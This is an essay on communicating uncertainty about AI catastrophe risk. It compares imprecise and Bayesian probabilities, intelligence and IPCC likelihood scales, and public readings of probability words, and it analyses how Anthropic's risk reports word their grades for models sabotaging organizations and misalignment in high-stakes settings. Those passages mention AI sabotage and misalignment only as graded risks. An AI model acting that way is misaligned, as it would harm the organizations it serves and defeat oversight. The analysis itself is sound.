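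People adopt imprecise probabilities to keep every opinion the evidence allows. Starting with a range that excludes the extremes can prevent inertia, where new evidence fails to narrow the range, but it also discards some of those opinions. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this dilemma, in which the ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with following only the evidence. Seamus Bradley answers that some imprecise models still do better overall than a single probability, judged by whether they are coherent, whether they can learn, and whether rewording the question changes the answer.

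New evidence can make a precise estimate vague. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, someone paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They then write a claim you know nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim face up, so it has landed heads only if the claim is true. Your probability for heads now ranges from 0% to 100%, and the same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. Defenders of using ranges accept this result because the toss has tied the coin to a question you know nothing about.

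### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians represent a person's belief in a claim by a single probability, called a credence, and update it as evidence arrives. They say this framework already accounts for ignorance through the credence's resilience, which describes how far new evidence would move it.

Lohn's die shows how this works. Suppose you think each unseen side has an independent 1/3 chance of carrying a star. Your probability for the next roll is 1/3. You can also work out what it would become if you saw the whole die:

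| Stars on the unseen sides | Chance of this | New probability of rolling a star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/6 |
| 1 | 44% | 2/6 |
| 2 | 22% | 3/6 |
| 3 | 4% | 4/6 |

The lowest and highest values in the last column are the Belief and the Plausibility. The Bayesian description therefore includes everything in Lohn's, and adds that there is only a 4% chance of ending up at 4/6. It also lets you work out what to pay for the ticket. But the added detail depends on the assumption about the unseen sides, which Lohn wanted to avoid making. That assumption is fairly harmless for a die, but for AI the answer depends largely on which assumption is chosen.

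As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, resilience also doesn't explain why someone should prefer to bet on the well-tested coin. Both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads, so a single bet on either is worth the same. Many Bayesians would call the preference a mistake. The difference between the coins matters when you can wait before betting, and most decisions about AI allow at least some waiting. A few practice tosses would tell you much more about the untested coin than about the well-tested one.

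A single probability is also easier to correct, because on ordinary questions we can score it and check how well calibrated its author is. Almost no outcome could count against a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn acknowledges that analysts have more practice with probabilities and may judge Belief and Plausibility less accurately, though he thinks the reverse is also possible. His main aim is to communicate risk better.

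### What each method asks of an expert

To give a figure above 10%, Hubinger only had to weigh everything he knew and settle on a number. Lohn would also ask him to rate the strength of the evidence on each side, leaving part of the scale for what he doesn't know. For a die, he could do this by counting the sides. For AI, Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, but an expert can hardly know that without knowing what is missing. Combining his answers with a colleague's would also require knowing how reliable each of them is and how much of their evidence they share.

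To give an imprecise probability, Hubinger would have to defend both ends of a range, for example by saying what evidence rules out a risk of 0.01% and what evidence rules out 60%. Officials would then need a rule for acting on the range, and being an expert on AI doesn't qualify him to supply one.

A Bayesian would ask the forecaster to name something he might learn, such as the result of a year's research on alignment, and to predict how much it would change his estimate. This prediction is also hard to make, but anyone could check it a year later.

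## Words, scales and confidence ratings, and how readers take them

Official reports on climate, security and AI often express experts' credences in words such as "unlikely" or "low confidence". Readers may take those words to mean something quite different from what the writers meant.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the warning, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that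 had approved the sentence for their odds. They had approved it without noticing that their estimates ranged from about 20% to 80%.

He and a colleague drew up a table of five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take twelve. The other three were "chances about even", "probably not" (around 30%) and "almost certainly not" (around 7%). An earlier version had eleven phrases, but he decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Even the shorter table was hard to stick to. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which would put it at around 30%, but his note to readers gives it odds of about one in four.

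Sherman Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and never to attach an adjective to it. President Biden broke this rule when he spoke of a "distinct possibility" before the invasion of Ukraine. Kent treated "could" as another way of saying "possible", so Hubinger's statement that AI "could kill all humans" doesn't indicate how likely that is.

Sherman Kent gave the name "poets" to colleagues who thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. He considered this view defeatist but admitted that many readers were poets too, and would miss his exact meaning however carefully he chose his words. Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" but not of "possible".

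### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, now gives its authors a fixed scale, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, a directive published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as *Analytic Standards* (2015).

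| Term (IPCC / US intelligence, where they differ) | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

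An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. If the chance were 40%, the climate scientist would call the event "about as likely as not" and the analyst would call it "unlikely".

The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything that is "very likely" is "likely" as well. In 2007, however, "likely" meant 66% to 90%, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*. Someone comparing an older climate report with a newer one could therefore find "likely" used with two meanings.

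Neither scale is much use for very small probabilities. The superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%. The first number is 19,000 times the second, but the IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely". The American scale goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for either. On that scale, the AI experts' 3% is "almost no chance", although 3% was enough to justify a worldwide halt in the earlier policy table.

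### Likelihood and confidence

Both systems rate confidence as well as likelihood. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how strong the evidence and agreement behind that judgment are. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high".

In 2007, the IPCC defined confidence, like likelihood, as a probability. "High confidence" meant about an eight-in-ten chance of being correct, and "low confidence" about two in ten. This made the two concepts hard to tell apart. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

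American intelligence had a similar problem. The October 2002 estimate that wrongly credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction did not explain its confidence statements, according to National Intelligence University. Two years later, Congress required evaluators to check whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, analyzes a sentence from an estimate on Iran that expresses "high confidence" but gives no likelihood. Readers learn that the analysts trust their evidence, but not whether that evidence implies a 60% or a 95% chance.

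To see how the two judgments fit together, take the 2026 expert panel's median forecast, a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In IPCC language, it might read:

*It is very unlikely that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 (low confidence).*

"Very unlikely" means a probability between 0% and 10%. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin, that experts disagree, or both, so the estimate could change a lot as more becomes known. It does not raise or lower the estimate itself. Readers could easily err in either direction. Someone who remembers the 2007 definition of "low confidence" would think the sentence had only a two-in-ten chance of being right, and would conclude that the risk is probably above 10%. Someone in a hurry might take "low" as further reassurance that the risk is small.

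ICD 203 reduces this danger by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An American analyst would need two:

*There is almost no chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. We have low confidence in this judgment because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.*

The second version also gives a reason for the low confidence, which tells the reader what kind of evidence might change the estimate.

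An IPCC author would probably not write the first version, because the guidance reserves stated likelihoods mainly for findings with high or very high confidence. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so, and not write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Applied to AI, these rules would give "limited evidence, low agreement" and no probability. That describes the debate fairly, but it would be of little help to a minister deciding whether to pay for a safety program.

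### What readers hear

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's terms. They showed Americans sentences from the 2007 climate report and asked for a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each one expressed. Some people saw only the sentences, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw the numerical range printed beside the term.

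Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* reports that answers matched the official definitions most often when the numbers were in the sentence, less often when people had only the table, and least often when they had neither. Sherman Kent's supporters had wanted to print his table inside the back cover of every intelligence estimate. Budescu's results suggest that this would have helped some readers, but less than putting the odds next to the words.

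People were least accurate with the most extreme terms, and their answers were too close to 50%. Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence in that study said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. The IPCC meant a chance above 90%, but most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numbers beside the most extreme terms doubled the share of answers that matched the official definitions.

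Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the range in front of them, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched it. Budescu told the writers that some people may have been unable to keep their own opinions about the climate out of their answers. His American results support this, since people's readings of the same term varied with their ideology and beliefs about climate change. Readers who already think AI doom is absurd, or certain, may well let that opinion affect how they read an AI company's "unlikely".

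Budescu worried that these readings would dilute the IPCC's message, and they do weaken warnings phrased as "very likely". For catastrophic risks, they should instead exaggerate the danger, because the usual phrase is "very unlikely". If people treat that phrase as the exact opposite of "very likely" on the scale, they will take it to mean about 30%, and a 2% risk described this way will seem 15 times larger. The distortion could be worse, because people in the American experiment disagreed more about negatively worded terms and pulled them further toward the middle of the scale. Officials who use words because they fear a small number would alarm people may therefore alarm them more.

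Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a numerical range with every probability term and to let authors narrow the range when they had the data. "Likely" might normally mean 60% to 85%, for example, but an author could write "likely (65%–75%)". This would help with small probabilities, since "very unlikely (0.1%–0.5%)" is much more informative than the standard 0% to 10%.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

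Experts sometimes leave out a range because they think giving one will make them look unsure of their subject. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). The topics included immigration and global warming. Some participants read a figure by itself, some with a numerical range, and some with a sentence saying the true figure might be higher or lower.

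People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* states the result a little more strongly, saying that numerical uncertainty does not make people lose trust in the source at all. A vague hedge such as "there is some uncertainty about this figure" doesn't tell readers how uncertain the figure is, so they may imagine more uncertainty than there is.

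This result is relevant to the complaint that Hubinger's 10% implied more expertise than anyone has. Giving a range might have corrected that impression without much harm to his credibility. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments used facts that statisticians had measured, with ranges that reflected ordinary measurement error. A range of 0.1% to 40% for human extinction does not come from measurement. A reader who trusts the number less after seeing that range has understood it correctly, and the author would still have to explain what the range means.

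People may not read percentages about extinction as carefully as they read unemployment figures. In 2022, the public's estimates of extinction risk varied more than a millionfold depending on the question's format and examples, so many people probably don't have a firm sense of how 2% differs from 0.2%.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth

In early 2025, space agencies had to explain a small and changing probability of disaster to a worldwide public. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was about 40 to 90 meters across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January, NASA gave it slightly more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimate reached 3.1% on February 18, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to about 0.3% the day after, and to 0.004% by February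 24.

Astronomers rate such objects on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which is for objects with at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the official description of that level, new observations will most likely bring the object down to 0, and the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. The scale therefore includes guidance on what to do as well as how worried to be, unlike the IPCC's terms and the American ones. But 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 while its probability of impact tripled, so anyone following only the level would have missed the change.

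The rise looked ominous, but it is a normal result of measuring an orbit more precisely. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers could say only that the asteroid would cross somewhere along a very long, thin strip of space, and that the Earth lay within the strip. Suppose the strip is 1.28 million kilometers long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometers wide, so the chance of a collision is

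12,800 / 1,280,000 = 1%.

New observations then rule out half of the strip. If the Earth is in the half that remains, it now takes up twice as large a share, so the probability is 2%. When the strip has shrunk to a third of its original length, the probability is 3%. The probability keeps rising until an observation rules out the part with the Earth in it, and then it drops to zero.

On average, astronomers should still have expected the estimate to stay the same. When they halve the strip, the Earth has an even chance of being in the half they rule out, so the 1% will become either 2% or 0%, which averages 1%. Of 300 asteroids that start at 1%, about 100 should reach 3%, and about three of those will hit. The estimates for the other 97 will rise and then fall to about zero, as 2024 YR4's did. The rise from 1% to 3% happens by chance, so it is no reason to expect 4% next.

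Before the impact probability peaked, the European Space Agency explained that such estimates often rise at first and then quickly fall to zero. It also told people that the asteroid had an almost 99% chance of passing safely. This matched Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice to give both sides of a risk, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. When the estimate collapsed, the agencies did not have to retract anything, because they had published a correct probability on each date and told people how it was likely to change.

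A recent rise in a consistent forecaster's estimate of AI risk is likewise no reason to expect another. But the rest of the explanation doesn't apply to AI. Astronomers knew which observations would settle the question and when they could make them, and they had a record of earlier asteroids whose impact probabilities had risen and then fallen to near zero. Nobody can say when the evidence about AI will be good enough for the estimates to settle near 0% or 100%.

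### Reassurance before an earthquake

In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake. On March 31, the government's civil protection department brought leading scientists to the city to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television reporter that the tremors were a favorable sign because they were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some victims' relatives said their families normally went outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because of what the officials had said.

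The scientists themselves had said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule it out. This was true, but it would also have been true without the tremors. A swarm of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one, although the chance usually stays low. Suppose the tremors had raised it from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 for the coming week. A large earthquake would have been unlikely at either level, so residents could not have learned from that word that the risk had risen a hundredfold. A family sleeping in an old stone house might have spent a few nights elsewhere if they had known about the increase.

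De Bernardinis went further than "unlikely" and told people, without good evidence, that the tremors had made them safer. In 2012, a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter. The prosecution argued that they had falsely reassured the public, though much of the press described the convictions as punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence.

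The asteroid and earthquake cases differ most in what people heard about whether the risk was rising or falling. In 2025 the public could follow the asteroid's impact probability as it rose, with an explanation of why. In L'Aquila, people heard before the earthquake that the risk had gone down when it had probably gone up, and they had no number that would have let them notice the error.

### How AI companies word their conclusions

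Since 2025, Anthropic has published several assessments of the catastrophic risk from its own models, all of which give their conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that the risk of AI systems acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". One of the two internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, who wrote his post about human extinction less than a year later.

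The two statements are compatible, because the pilot report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and Hubinger's post was mostly about later, stronger systems. But a newspaper reader who saw "very low" one year and "10%" the next could reasonably think the company had raised its estimate.

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* summarizes four kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | Grade in February 2026 |
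|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organizations that use them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI automating research in important fields | "Very low" |
| AI helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI helping people make new chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The summary gives no numerical range for any of these grades. The last one combines a likelihood with something like a confidence rating, though under ICD 203, analysts should put the two in separate sentences. Just below the table, Anthropic describes the risks in all four areas as "low", so "low" seems to include "very low", just as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely".

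In August, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In assessing an unreleased model, it also said it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. A headline about the grade would leave out this statement, which is about confidence rather than likelihood and would matter even if the grade had stayed the same.

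The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its grade on a series of smaller claims, many of which contain their own probability word. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely", and so does the company's testing. Two other kinds of evidence, from deliberately badly trained models and from the actual training process, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", a phrase that is on neither official scale.

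Whether two "unlikely"s and two "somewhat unlikely"s add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the four kinds of evidence overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 30% and "somewhat unlikely" 40%, and that each figure is what someone would conclude from that evidence alone after starting at even odds. If the four are independent, we can multiply the odds:

3/7 × 4/6 × 4/6 × 3/7 ≈ 0.082,

which is a probability of about 7.5%, and "very unlikely" on both scales. If all four rest on the same underlying observations, the probability stays near 30%, which is only "unlikely". The percentages are invented and Anthropic may mean much lower ones, but the difficulty would be the same. A reader who has only the words can't check the step from the smaller claims to the larger one.

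The evaluation group METR has reviewed both editions. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its "very low" grade for automated research. A reader can agree with that judgment of the argument and still believe that the risk is very low. For the August edition, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report, so METR's involvement alone should not raise readers' confidence in the "low" grade very much.

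Anthropic uses different language again when it writes for investors. It told them that its models could possibly develop so fast that it would be unable to put adequate safeguards in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). A company selling shares has good legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, however improbable. Sherman Kent wanted to save "possible" for cases that mattered, so investors learn even less about the odds from the word than his readers did.

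Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In Lohn's terms, "we cannot rule it out" is a statement about Plausibility and does not specify Belief.

### What official bodies write and ask for

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, also relies mostly on words. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary on an independent website, says the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity "remains uncertain". It also says practical obstacles may still hold back people who want to make biological weapons, but how much is difficult to assess. The tracker labels loss of control over AI "uncertain".

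"Uncertain" could mean that experts agree the chance is about even, that they disagree, or that hardly anyone has useful evidence. The IPCC's terms for these are "about as likely as not", "low agreement" and "limited evidence". A government might respond to low agreement by asking the experts to explain their differences, and to limited evidence by paying for experiments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Companies can choose how to express the estimate. They can give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, use a score such as "moderate", or describe the probability as "unlikely" and the severity as "high". The code does not assign numerical ranges to these words, so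 two companies could both report "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 30%.

### What "very low" tells a reader

If a company calls a risk "very low" without giving a range, readers still learn that the authors consider it smaller than one they would call "low". If the authors add "not negligible", they also consider it large enough to deserve attention. Readers who know how the same authors have graded other risks can put the risks in rough order.

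A reader can't turn the grade "very low" into a probability. It is not a likelihood term on either official scale, and in IPCC reports it is a level of *confidence*. The grade also describes a risk, which depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. If an event would kill everyone alive, a one-in-a-million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance means 80 million. People could call either risk "very low", depending on whether they were thinking of the probability or the number of deaths.

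Readers also can't always tell which event has the very low probability. The February edition defines catastrophic risk by its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, but sets no minimum death toll. Its section on sabotage focuses on actions that would increase the chance of a later catastrophe by at least half. Suppose sabotage would raise that chance from 2% to 3%, and the chance of such sabotage is 5%. The possibility of sabotage then adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Someone could call the sabotage risk "very low" because of the 5% chance of sabotage or because of the 0.05-point increase in the chance of catastrophe, which is a hundred times smaller.

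Changes in a grade are also hard to interpret. If each grade covered a tenfold range, a risk could move from "very low" to "low" by rising slightly, from 0.09% to 0.11%, or more than eightyfold, from 0.011% to 0.9%. Anthropic's remark that the evidence might still support "very low" suggests that the August change was closer to the slight increase, but only the company knows where the boundary between the grades is. The category's name also changed, from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the two grades may not describe exactly the same event.

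In February, Anthropic also said it believed that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Outsiders can't repeat that test with "very low" as an input. In the earlier policy table, a research program was worthwhile if the risk of extinction was above 0.01%, and mandatory testing if it was above 0.1%. A "very low" risk could fall below both thresholds, between them or above both. Given even a wide range, such as 0.001% to 0.1%, readers could tell that testing was not worth its cost under those assumptions and that the research program might or might not be.
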